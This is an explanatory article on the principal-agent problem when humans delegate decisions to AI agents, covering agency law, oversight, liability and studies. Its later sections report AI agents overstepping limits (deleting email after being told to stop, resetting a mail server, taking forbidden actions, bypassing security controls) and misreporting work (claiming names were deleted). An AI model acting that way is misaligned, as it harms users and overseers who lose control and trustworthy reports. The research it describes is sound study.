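# Delegation and Oversight: The Principal-Agent Problem When Humans Hand Decisions to AI Agents

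## What principals, agents, delegation and oversight are

The principal-agent problem arises whenever one person acts for another who cannot fully see or control the work. The agent is the person who acts, and the principal is the person or body the agent acts for, who bears the result. Patients are principals to their doctors, as landlords are to their letting agents and shareholders are to their company's managers. To delegate is to give an agent the power to decide or act without asking each time. The principal gains time and skill but loses some control. Oversight is everything the principal then does to find out what the agent does and correct it. Economists have developed a formal theory of the problem since the 1970s, and courts have worked out rules for principals and agents over centuries. Both are now relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal rather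 than only answering questions.

### Agency in economics and in law

Economists usually start from the definition in Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). In an agency relationship, one or more people engage someone else under a contract to do something for them, and delegate some of the decisions to that person. This delegation is the most important part of the definition, and it ranges from almost nothing, for a courier carrying a sealed parcel along a fixed route, to a great deal, for a lawyer settling a claim. Jensen and Meckling argued that if both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal, and that neither side can prevent this without cost. They expected to find the problem in universities, cooperatives, unions and government bureaus, and at every level of management inside a firm. Their epigraph comes from Adam Smith,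 who wrote in 1776 that company directors, managing other people's money, would not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching their own.

In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) required only that an agent choose one of several actions and that the choice affect a principal's welfare. The two need no contract between them. Under this definition, a driver who causes a collision is the agent of the person who suffers the damage, and a polluter is the agent of society. Arrow conceded that this was an odd use of language.

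No court would call that driver an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the main American reference for the common law of agency, which judges in English-speaking countries have built up case by case. Under its section 1.01, principal and agent must both assent to the arrangement, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf and be subject to the principal's control. The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that control includes the power to give new instructions midway and to dismiss the agent, even where dismissal breaks a contract.

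These conditions can decide cases. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), which DeMott discusses, the sponsors of a successful ballot initiative in California wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials had declined to. The US Supreme Court did not let them. The majority held that the sponsors were not agents of California because they owed the state no fiduciary duty and were not under its control. An economist could still study them as agents of the voters, who stood to gain or lose by how well the sponsors argued. The legal and economic definitions differ even on the business corporation. Jensen and Meckling saw a pure agency relationship between stockholders and manager, whereas the American Law Institute, as Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents*, finds no "true agency" between shareholders and directors.

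The difference arises because lawyers and economists ask different questions. Lawyers ask whether the agent's act binds the principal, for example whether a company must pay for an order its purchasing manager signed. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) therefore centres its definition on the agent's power to affect the principal's legal relations. Economists ask who gains and who loses from the agent's choices, and how different terms would change those choices. Similarly, lawyers use "authority" to mean the power to bind the principal, while economists use it to mean the right to decide.

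Computer scientists define an agent without reference to a principal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) traces their definition to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so a thermostat would qualify. Lord Herschell, an English judge whom Kolt quotes, complained as early as 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". The American Law Institute took the view in 2006 that computer programs are, "at present", instruments of the people who use them and cannot be agents in law. Calling software an AI agent therefore does not determine its legal standing. In the economic sense, though, it does have a principal, since somebody hands it decisions and bears the result.

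### Delegation and discretion

Kolt writes that people delegate when they lack the skill to do something themselves or when delegation is more efficient. Delegation can free the principal's time for other work, and delegating to machines also offers speed and scale. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that sorts and answers a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour, all day.

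Delegating a task divides up work, but it also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who must answer for the outcome (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). The agent receives discretion, the range of actions it may choose among without asking. Some discretion is deliberate, but much of it comes from incomplete instructions. In an example from Kolt, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify the platform, the goods, the customers or the permissible sales methods, so the agent has to decide all of these.

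How much an agent can do is separate from how often it must ask its user. Feng and colleagues compare a program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised with one that has many tools and stops to ask for its user's views. The program with many tools could do much more harm unsupervised than the calculator program, which is a reason to have it ask.

The running example is a manufacturer that receives 2,000 invoices a month. A clerk needs three minutes for each invoice to compare it with the order and the delivery note, check the supplier's bank details and pay. That comes to 100 hours a month, and the company is thinking of giving the work to an AI agent.

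### Hidden action and hidden information

If the company could see everything the agent did and knew everything the agent knew, it could correct each mistake. Arrow distinguished two ways principals fall short of this.

In the case of hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, only an imperfect sign of it. For example, a patient can see whether an illness clears up, but not whether the doctor has been as diligent as possible. Recovery also depends on chance, so a careless doctor's patient may still get better. Arrow observed that if recovery depended only on the doctor's effort, the patient could infer that effort from the outcome.

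Hidden information is something relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not. Kolt's example is a job candidate, who knows more about their own competence than the employer does. Even a principal who sees exactly what an agent does may be unable to judge whether it was the right thing to do. Economists often call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection". Arrow disliked this usage because both terms come from insurance and strictly fit only special cases.

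Hidden action is a problem when the company finds that it has paid a bill twice, because the bank statement looks the same whether the AI agent skipped the check for duplicates or the supplier sent the same bill under a new number. Whether the agent can recognise a well-forged invoice is hidden information, which is difficult to discover. The agent may be unable to give a reliable answer and, as Kolt notes, buyers find it hard to establish in advance how a general-purpose assistant will perform at a specialised business task.

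### Oversight before, during and after

A principal can step in before, during or after the agent's actions. Monitoring is the part of oversight that gathers information on the agent's conduct. Jensen and Meckling used the word more broadly, to include budget limits and operating rules.

Approval happens before the agent acts. The clerk can approve payments one at a time, or the company can write rules that approve a whole class of them in advance. Either way, a payment that fails the test never leaves the account, so approval is the only kind of oversight that can prevent every loss it detects. It can't catch a fault that is hidden from the request, such as a forged invoice with a plausible order number. It also takes a lot of work, and Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing each action of an AI agent defeats the purpose of having one. Reviewers are then tempted to approve requests without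 reading them, which Feng and colleagues call rubber-stamping.

A clerk who watches the agent during the task can stop a run of bad payments after the third, but the first three have already gone out. This works only if the clerk is paying attention and the agent is slow enough to interrupt. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts when little goes wrong. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines so fast that their operators lack the data to intervene before the action is complete.

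An audit takes place after the fact. The auditor has the whole record and can notice patterns that no single payment reveals, such as a supplier's prices creeping up month by month. The company can then change its rules or try to recover the money. However, an audit cannot prevent the loss it uncovers, and Baum and colleagues stress that some harms take shape only over many small actions, by which time much of the damage has happened. This limitation matters more when an action is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, deleting a database or executing a trade. A later check may be enough for a draft, but a payment to a fraudster, like a trade, is hard to reverse.

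### Four ways to pay an invoice

The company can combine delegation and oversight in many ways. Four of them mark out the range.

| Arrangement | What the AI agent does | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Full human decision | Reads invoices and points out discrepancies | Decides on and makes every payment |
| Approval of every payment | Checks each invoice and prepares the payment | Approves or refuses each payment before money moves |
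| Approval of exceptions | Pays invoices under $5,000 that match an order from a known supplier | Decides on all the others |
| Full delegation | Pays all invoices | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

If a person must approve every payment before it is made, that person is in the loop. Under full delegation the human is at most on the loop, watching and able to intervene. Engineers have long graded automation this way. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlling undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Full human decision roughly matches their operator level, approval of exceptions their approver level, and full delegation their observer level.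 They insist that the level is a design choice, separate from capability, so the manufacturer could run identical software under all four arrangements.

The time saved is easy to overestimate. If the clerk approves every payment and reads each invoice as carefully as before, the work still takes close to 100 hours a month, and the clerk can save much time only by reading less. If one invoice in ten is an exception, approving only the exceptions takes ten hours, but nobody looks at the other 1,800 invoices before the money goes out.

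Actual firms are somewhere in the upper half of the table. In October 2026, the card network Visa and the payments companies BILL and Billtrust began a pilot in which AI agents pay invoices from start to finish through suppliers' websites. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as the first live pilot of this kind. The buyer still approves the invoice, according to *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (Radar Digital, 2026). Small businesses have shown more interest in AI that tracks their bills than in AI that pays those bills, according to *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (PYMNTS, 2026).

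Moving down the table can also remove safeguards that nobody had thought of as oversight of the agent. Companies commonly have one employee order goods, another record the invoice and a third release the money, so that fraud requires accomplices. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes the danger that an AI agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can perform all three steps under a single identity.

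### The chain of principals

The clerk in the example is the AI agent's principal but also an agent of the company, employed to look after its money. The clerk is the user, who gives the AI agent its task. The company is the deploying firm, which decides what the software may do and bears the loss when a payment is misdirected. The developer trained the underlying model and shaped its conduct before the company deployed it, and has commercial interests of its own.

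An AI agent may itself delegate to sub-agents, such as one that reads scanned invoices and another that verifies bank details. Feng and colleagues therefore count both humans and AI systems as users, so an AI agent can use other agents while someone uses it. Human agents delegate too. The American Law Institute lets an agent appoint a subagent only if authorized to do so, and holds the appointing agent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. It also provides for coprincipals, who share one agent in the same matter. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in long chains of delegation, a slight misunderstanding of what the principal wanted can pass from one agent to the next because each carries out its instruction without questioning it. The clerk who reads the log at the end may be seeing the work of five programs when the company knowingly engaged only one.

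Every arrangement in the table has drawbacks. When the agent decides, the company bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes. Having a clerk check the decisions takes hours and causes delays, and the clerk still misses whatever they cannot see. The principal has to weigh these drawbacks when choosing how to combine delegation and oversight.

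## Authority, duty and liability in the law of agency

How much a principal can lose by delegating depends partly on the courts. If an agent orders the wrong goods or injures a third party, a judge may make the principal pay, make the agent pay, or leave the loss with the third party. Judges developed these rules for human agents, who have money and jobs to lose. AI agents have neither, and lawyers disagree about how much of the law still works for them.

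### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts with actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. The principal need not have mentioned the act. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant a document, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the telephone. The assistant pays a courier $150, although two other services would have charged $100 and $75. The employer set a deadline but no budget, so the assistant probably had implied authority to use the most expensive service. Desai and Riedl also cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that authority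 to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

Suppose the manufacturer from the running example lets its AI agent pay invoices under $5,000 that match an order from a known supplier. A human clerk with these instructions would have implied authority to pay a $20 bank fee for sending euros to a German supplier. The clerk would not have authority to split an $8,000 invoice into two $4,000 payments, because no clerk could reasonably believe the company wanted that.

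Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that apparent authority depends on the third party's reasonable belief, whereas actual authority depends on the agent's. Both beliefs must trace back to something the principal said or did. Suppose a firm dismisses its buyer on Monday without telling its suppliers. On Tuesday the buyer orders steel from a supplier who has filled the firm's orders for years. The buyer's actual authority ended on Monday, but under the American Law Institute's rules that does not by itself end apparent authority, so the firm must pay for the steel.

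The manufacturer could get into the same position by writing to its suppliers that an AI agent now handles all billing questions, while its internal instructions allow the agent only to make payments. A supplier asks for a 2% late-payment charge, and the agent agrees. If the agent were a person, the supplier could probably hold the company to the charge, because it had no way of knowing about the internal limit. A limit on an agent's authority protects the principal against outsiders only if they know of the limit or have reason to suspect it.

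A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes this as a one-sided expression of assent that binds the principal as if the agent had acted with actual authority. If a gallery assistant with a $2,000 limit buys a painting for $3,000, the owner ratifies the purchase by hanging the painting in the window with a price tag. Ratification requires an existing agency relationship, or at least a claim to one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* recounts a case about unlawful text-message advertising in which the plaintiff argued that five defendants had ratified a message sent by the firm AC Referral. The federal appeals court disagreed because AC Referral had not been acting as their agent.

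A company's response to an audit can ratify a purchase that its AI agent had no authority to make. When the manufacturer's clerk reads the log at the end of the month and finds that the agent paid a $7,000 invoice without approval, the clerk can object to the supplier at once. If the clerk instead accepts the goods and records the payment as correct, the company will find it hard to disown the purchase later.

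### What agents owe and what principals answer for

A human agent owes the principal loyalty, obedience, care and disclosure. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not represent or take a benefit from the other side, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else. The principal can consent to such conduct only after the agent has disclosed the material facts in good faith. Desai and Riedl point out that loyalty is supposed to spare the principal from spelling out everything the agent may and may not do, which is why it matters so much when instructions are incomplete.

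Obedience means staying within actual authority and following lawful instructions. Care means acting with the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, and agents with special skills are held to a higher standard. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, summarise disclosure as passing on facts that the agent knows, or has reason to know, the principal would want. Human agents have a financial stake in the limits of their authority. An agent who breaches these duties may have to pay damages, give up accrued pay or hand over any profit. If the agent keeps to them, the principal must reimburse the agent's expenses and cover legal costs that arise from authorised acts.

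An agent's contract with an outsider binds the principal if the agent had actual or apparent authority. If the agent conceals that there is a principal, the agent also becomes a party to the contract, because the outsider could judge only the agent's ability to pay. This rule does not protect an outsider who deals with a program, because a program has no funds.

Outside contract, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. This is called vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). An employee here means an agent whose principal may control the manner and means of the work. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist on the morning round, the employer is liable. The employer is probably not liable if the driver has borrowed the van for a weekend away, because the trip serves no purpose of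 the employer's. The distinction can be subtle. According to Cheong and colleagues, drunkenness in working hours can fall within the scope of employment for seamen but not for truck drivers.

Vicarious liability does not require the employer to be at fault. If a human clerk carelessly sends one supplier's bank details to another, the manufacturer is liable for the loss, however well it trained the clerk. The clerk is also personally liable, but the supplier will usually prefer to sue the manufacturer because it has more money.

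### Whether software can be a legal agent

The American Law Institute views programs as only instruments, which fits its definition of agency because a program cannot assent to anything. Kolt notes that the drafters cited a single article in support and none of the earlier scholarship that took the opposite view. He also reads their phrase "at present" as leaving room for a different rule if technology advances.

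The scholars Kolt surveys disagree about applying agency law to AI systems. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for it grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman argues that agency law stops being useful exactly where AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque enough to cause the worst trouble. A principal is not liable for an agent's acts beyond actual or apparent authority, so the more surprising a system's conduct, the more easily its user could disown it. Chesterman's objection is strong for anyone worried about oversight. A company cannot claim that its own instrument exceeded its authority, so treating an AI agent as an instrument can leave the user with more responsibility than treating it as a legal agent would.

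American legislatures made rules for contracts formed by software without deciding the question. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute that every state except New York has since adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, the law treats such a program as a tool. Section 14, as it appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. UETA's introductory note adds that the machine's acts bind its user. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made through electronic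 agents, but only where the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and it leaves open when an action meets that condition.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as covering AI agents that shop for consumers. The difficulty is the intention that a contract requires, which, according to the Act's official comments, comes from how the machine is programmed and used. The AI company TinyFish observes that the drafters' examples were stock systems that reorder goods when they fall below a set level, where anyone can read the intention in the code. The drafters also foresaw programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left those to the courts.

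The law firm Proskauer gives examples that would test the rule. In one, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and the AI agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. In another, the developer has built the agent to favour a partner retailer, so the developer's intention differs from the user's. Under UETA's section on errors, a party's remedies depend partly on whether the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as having a person confirm each order. Beyond that, the ordinary law of mistake applies between buyer and seller. A user who tries to recover the money from the developer will have to contend with the terms of service, which for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility and asked the user to indemnify the developer.

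### Rulings on chatbots and screening software

The best-known ruling on the question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. The ruling records that in November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced fare after travelling. It also linked to a page that said the opposite, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice Given by Website*. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot".

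In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the tribunal member understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. Low (2024) identifies this reply as one of two key passages. *Business Law Today* reports an award of about C$650 plus interest and fees.

Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a company that had taken such care would also have to pay. The law firm Jones Walker adds that the decision does not bind American courts and concerned a simple case of misinformation. The firm still expects that autonomy will rarely be a complete defence.

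In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a software company for discrimination after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its screening system and was rejected every time, sometimes within an hour, according to Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* The statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not his prospective employer. The court dismissed part of the case but let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. The court did not treat the software itself as a legal agent, and it had not yet decided whether anyone had discriminated. The ruling matters because it lets liability reach a vendor to whom employers have handed part of a decision, whereas *Moffatt* kept liability with the company that put the chatbot in front of customers.

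In *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), Baker McKenzie interprets a California statute as rejecting the defence that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. The firm expects ordinary product law, including the rules on defects and failures to warn, to play a significant part in lawsuits there.

### Agency law as a guide to AI agents

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems of hidden information, discretion, loyalty and further delegation in AI agents, without claiming that they are legal agents. He doubts that the usual solutions will work. Payment may not change how an AI agent pursues a goal, monitoring may fail against software that works at great speed and scale, and nobody knows how to penalize a program with fines or social disapproval. He would prefer to require AI agents to serve wider social interests along with the user's, to make their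 development and operation more visible, and to divide liability among those who design, operate and use them.

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, are more optimistic. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them. Their main example is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program sends requests to another. An AI agent told to buy blueberries at no more than $4 a pint can buy nothing unless the shop's system accepts the order. Online commerce already has card networks, refund policies and marketplaces that keep a buyer's card number from the seller, all of which arose because strangers trade at a distance. Engineers can also build software that reports to its principal and has little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can always keep quiet. Desai and Riedl find that computer science lacks any treatment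 of loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train for loyalty.

Their argument is most convincing for purchases, where the seller has its own reasons to verify an order. It is less convincing when the agent works inside the principal's own accounts. An email service will carry out a deletion that arrives with the user's credentials, whatever the user told the agent. An interface can limit what an agent is able to do, but those limits match what the agent is permitted to do only if somebody has set them that way.

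Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI agents cannot yet fill the role of a legal agent at all. They collect failures under each duty:

- On loyalty, they cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and some even promoted payday loans, when the system's instructions prompted them to.
- On disclosure, they describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from one memory file, but they were still in its current session.
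- On care, another agent reset an entire mail server in order to delete a single email.
- On obedience, a false display name was enough for an impostor to obtain administrator access from an agent.

Human agents also take kickbacks and make terrible mistakes, so examples like these cannot establish on their own that AI agents are unfit, and newer models may avoid many of these failures. The argument about control and accountability is more durable. When a human agent breaks a duty, the principal knows whom to sue. This is harder to determine for an AI agent because the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the application's developer and the user all shape what the agent does, and the user has no contract with most of the others.

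### Whom liability can deter

An accounts clerk who knowingly pays a friend's false invoice risks dismissal, a lawsuit and a ruined reputation. These risks deter most clerks, so the employer can check less. The manufacturer can prevent its AI agent's next bad payment by switching the agent off or changing supplier, but the prospect of being switched off does not deter the agent the way dismissal deters a clerk. Desai and Riedl caution against treating the negative scores a model receives in training as punishments, since software does not weigh penalties as a rational person would.

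The law therefore has to deter people and firms. The developer can train and test the model, the deploying firm can restrict what the agent can do and require approvals, and the user can give clear instructions and read the results. Cheong and colleagues warn that a victim will struggle to prove whose decision caused the harm, because the defendants hold the logs and prompts that contain the evidence. They also think vicarious liability fits badly, because courts decide what falls within the scope of employment by looking at motives and human failings, and a program doesn't leave its work for personal reasons. They suggest strict liability for defined kinds of harm, along with presumptions against whichever defendant controls the evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability and presumptions in this way for defective products.

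Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than was reasonable. The difference affects how much a principal will check. Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent sometimes sends a supplier's bank details to the wrong company, and that each leak costs the supplier $10,000. The clerk's time costs $40 an hour. The remaining figures are invented too:

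| Checking per month | Cost of checking | Chance of a leak | Expected harm to suppliers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 10 hours | $400 | 10% | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| 40 hours | $1,600 | 5% | $500 | $2,100 |

Ten hours of checking is best for everyone overall. With no liability, the company would not check at all. Under strict liability, it bears the full cost and chooses ten hours. Under negligence, if the court regards ten hours as reasonable care, the company can either spend $400 on checking and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to owe $3,000, so it again chooses ten hours.

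Negligence and strict liability give the company different incentives when the court cannot see how carefully the clerk checked. Suppose the clerk clicks "approve" on everything, which takes $50 worth of time and leaves the risk at 30%. A court that finds a complete record of approvals may conclude that the company took care. If it does, empty approvals are the company's cheapest choice under negligence. Under strict liability, they cost the company $3,050, compared with $1,400 for real checking.

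A negligence rule also encourages a company to delegate too much. With ten hours of checking, suppliers still lose $1,000 a month on average, and a careful company does not have to compensate them. If the AI agent saves the company $900 a month after the cost of checking, the company will use it, although suppliers lose more than the company gains. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for those losses, so it would keep the work with the clerk.

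Strict liability may not encourage checking when the defendant is too poor to pay for the harm. If the company could pay at most $1,500 before going bankrupt, its expected bill would be $450 without checking and $550 with ten hours of it ($400 for the clerk plus a 10% chance of paying $1,500), so it would stop checking. Under negligence it would still check, because spending $400 on the clerk would avoid an expected $450 in damages. For small firms whose agents could do great damage, strict liability therefore works well only alongside compulsory insurance or a solvent co-defendant.

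It also matters which firm is liable. If only the developer had to pay for leaks, the manufacturer would have no financial reason to check. If only the manufacturer had to pay, the developer would make the model safer only to the extent that customers would pay more for it. The calculation supports strict liability for the deploying firm where outsiders are at risk and it is hard to verify whether the firm really checked, with a claim against the developer if the model was defective. Terms of service that disclaim all liability would defeat that claim.

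These rules concern harm to others. When an AI agent deletes its own user's files, the user already bears the loss and so has a reason to be careful even without legal liability. Much of the available evidence on AI agents exceeding their authority concerns harm to their own users.

### How often AI agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, published in October 2026 by Zhang, Li and colleagues, mainly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a test designed around the legal idea of authority. The researchers began with 44 documented cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond what its user asked, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the user has not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent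 to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but posting there under the user's name would exceed its authority.

The test environment allows the agent to post, but the agent can finish the task without posting. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but does not volunteer where the limits are. The researchers ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another AI model judged each run, and a human who labelled 100 of the runs agreed with it on 97% of the authorization verdicts.

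The agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. Runs that completed the task included a forbidden action about as often (19.1%), so a user cannot infer from a finished job that the agent kept to its instructions. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate.

Zhang and colleagues also compared matched pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. They overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action caused direct harm to safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it did not, but this difference was not statistically significant. An agent that oversteps without causing harm has still breached the duty of obedience in the legal sense, though a human agent might owe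 little or nothing in damages.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the overall rate of 19.2% that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go too far in one. The test cannot support that inference. They built the tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong and added pressures known to make agents overstep, so the rate for everyday work could be much lower. On the other hand, the judge looked only for the actions on each list and would have missed any others. The tasks also had a limit of five minutes, whereas firms increasingly want agents for jobs that last hours. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

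Agents took the forbidden action in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. The association held after controlling for model, framework, effort and subject area, but it doesn't prove that asking caused the better conduct, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to notice. The simulated user answered every question and refused every improper request, which busy people may not do.

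Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 in which users described a failure in how an agent carried out delegated work. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the failures, acted outside the scope of the task in 7.5%, took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking in 4.2%, got around a security control in 1.3%, and asked for permission when they should have carried on in 1.2%.

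These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues presented 73 experienced users with written scenarios, and the failures those users had met most often did not match the ones most common on Reddit. Five of the 17 who judged the scenario about security controls had experienced that failure. Users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so complaints may leave out some of them.

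### Misread instructions and known limits

A human agent who exceeds a limit has either misunderstood it or ignored it, and the law treats the two differently. If the misunderstanding was reasonable, the agent had actual authority, and the principal bears the cost. If it was careless, the agent may have breached the duty of care. An agent who understood the limit and crossed it has disobeyed. The order for 101 packs of dog food is a misreading. In another of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the AI agent pays £250, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

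It is often difficult to tell which of these happened with AI agents. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a forbidden action occurred, but did not try to establish why. In one of their runs, the user asked for a target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent searched directories outside the workspace and read a private finance file. It may have interpreted the request broadly or disregarded the request's limits.

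The same uncertainty surrounds a February 2026 incident recounted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages and kept going after she ordered it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

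Yue's real inbox was much larger, and her instruction appears to have dropped out when the software condensed the material to fit the model's working memory. If so, the instruction was not available to the agent when it acted. When Yue later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". A human assistant who said this would be confessing to disobedience, but the agent's admission is weak evidence either way because, as Cheong and colleagues point out, a model's account of its reasoning need not match how it reached its decision.

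The research that described the mail-server reset also contains a clearer case of a known limit. Someone other than the agent's owner made a request concerning the owner's files. The agent recognised that it should consult the owner first, but complied without doing so.

Clearer wording and a habit of asking can prevent misreadings, but they do little if an agent sees the limit and exceeds it anyway, or has lost the instruction. The principal then needs a restriction that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, such as a bank that rejects any payment above $5,000. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission to read her mail but not to delete it, the messages would have been safe whichever explanation is right.

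## Why agents are costly and why principals both reward and monitor them

A restriction such as a bank's payment limit can stop an agent from taking an action, but it can't make the agent work hard. A principal who wants hard work from a human agent usually has to reward it. The basic economic model of hidden action shows what this reward costs and why monitoring the agent as well lowers the cost. The agent in this model is a person, because whether AI agents respond to pay at all is a separate question.

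### Paying for work that nobody can see

Suppose the manufacturer has paid a supplier $100 too much and hires a freelance bookkeeper to get the money back. She succeeds with probability 0.8 if she works through the records and argues the case, and with probability 0.5 if she shirks and only sends a standard letter. The extra work costs her $9 in time and trouble, the letter costs her nothing, and she has no better offer. The company sees only whether the money comes back. It cannot fine her, so the least it can pay her is nothing. As in the basic model taught by MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), the company, as principal, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

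If the company could watch her, it would pay her $9 only if she did the work, and keep $80 − $9 = $71 on average. Since it can't, she could take the $9 and send the letter anyway. With no pay, she sends the letter and the company gets $50 on average.

The company can instead promise her a bonus *b* if the money comes back. Working then gives her 0.8*b* − 9 on average, and shirking gives her 0.5*b*. She works only if

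0.8*b* − 9 ≥ 0.5*b*, which means 0.3*b* ≥ 9, or *b* ≥ 30.

The smallest bonus that makes work worthwhile is therefore $30. Her expected pay is 0.8 × 30 = $24, but the work costs her only $9. The remaining $15 is her agency rent, the amount she gains above the least she would have accepted. She receives it because the bonus rewards luck as well as work. She could earn $15 on average just by sending the letter, so the company has to leave her at least that well off when she works. The company keeps 80 − 24 = $56, more than $50 but well short of $71.

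The rent is a transfer from the company to the bookkeeper, so it wastes nothing. Waste occurs when less money is at stake and worthwhile work goes undone. If the overpayment were $70, the work would raise the expected recovery by $21 at a cost of $9. But the company would expect to keep only $32 if it offered the bonus, compared with $35 if it didn't, so it would settle for the letter. The same happens with any overpayment between $30 and $80.

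Holmstrom (2018), in his Nobel lecture, cautions against taking "effort" literally in models like this. It can stand for any choice that helps the principal but that the agent would rather not make, such as admitting a mistake or turning down a friend's business.

### Why monitoring makes pay cheaper

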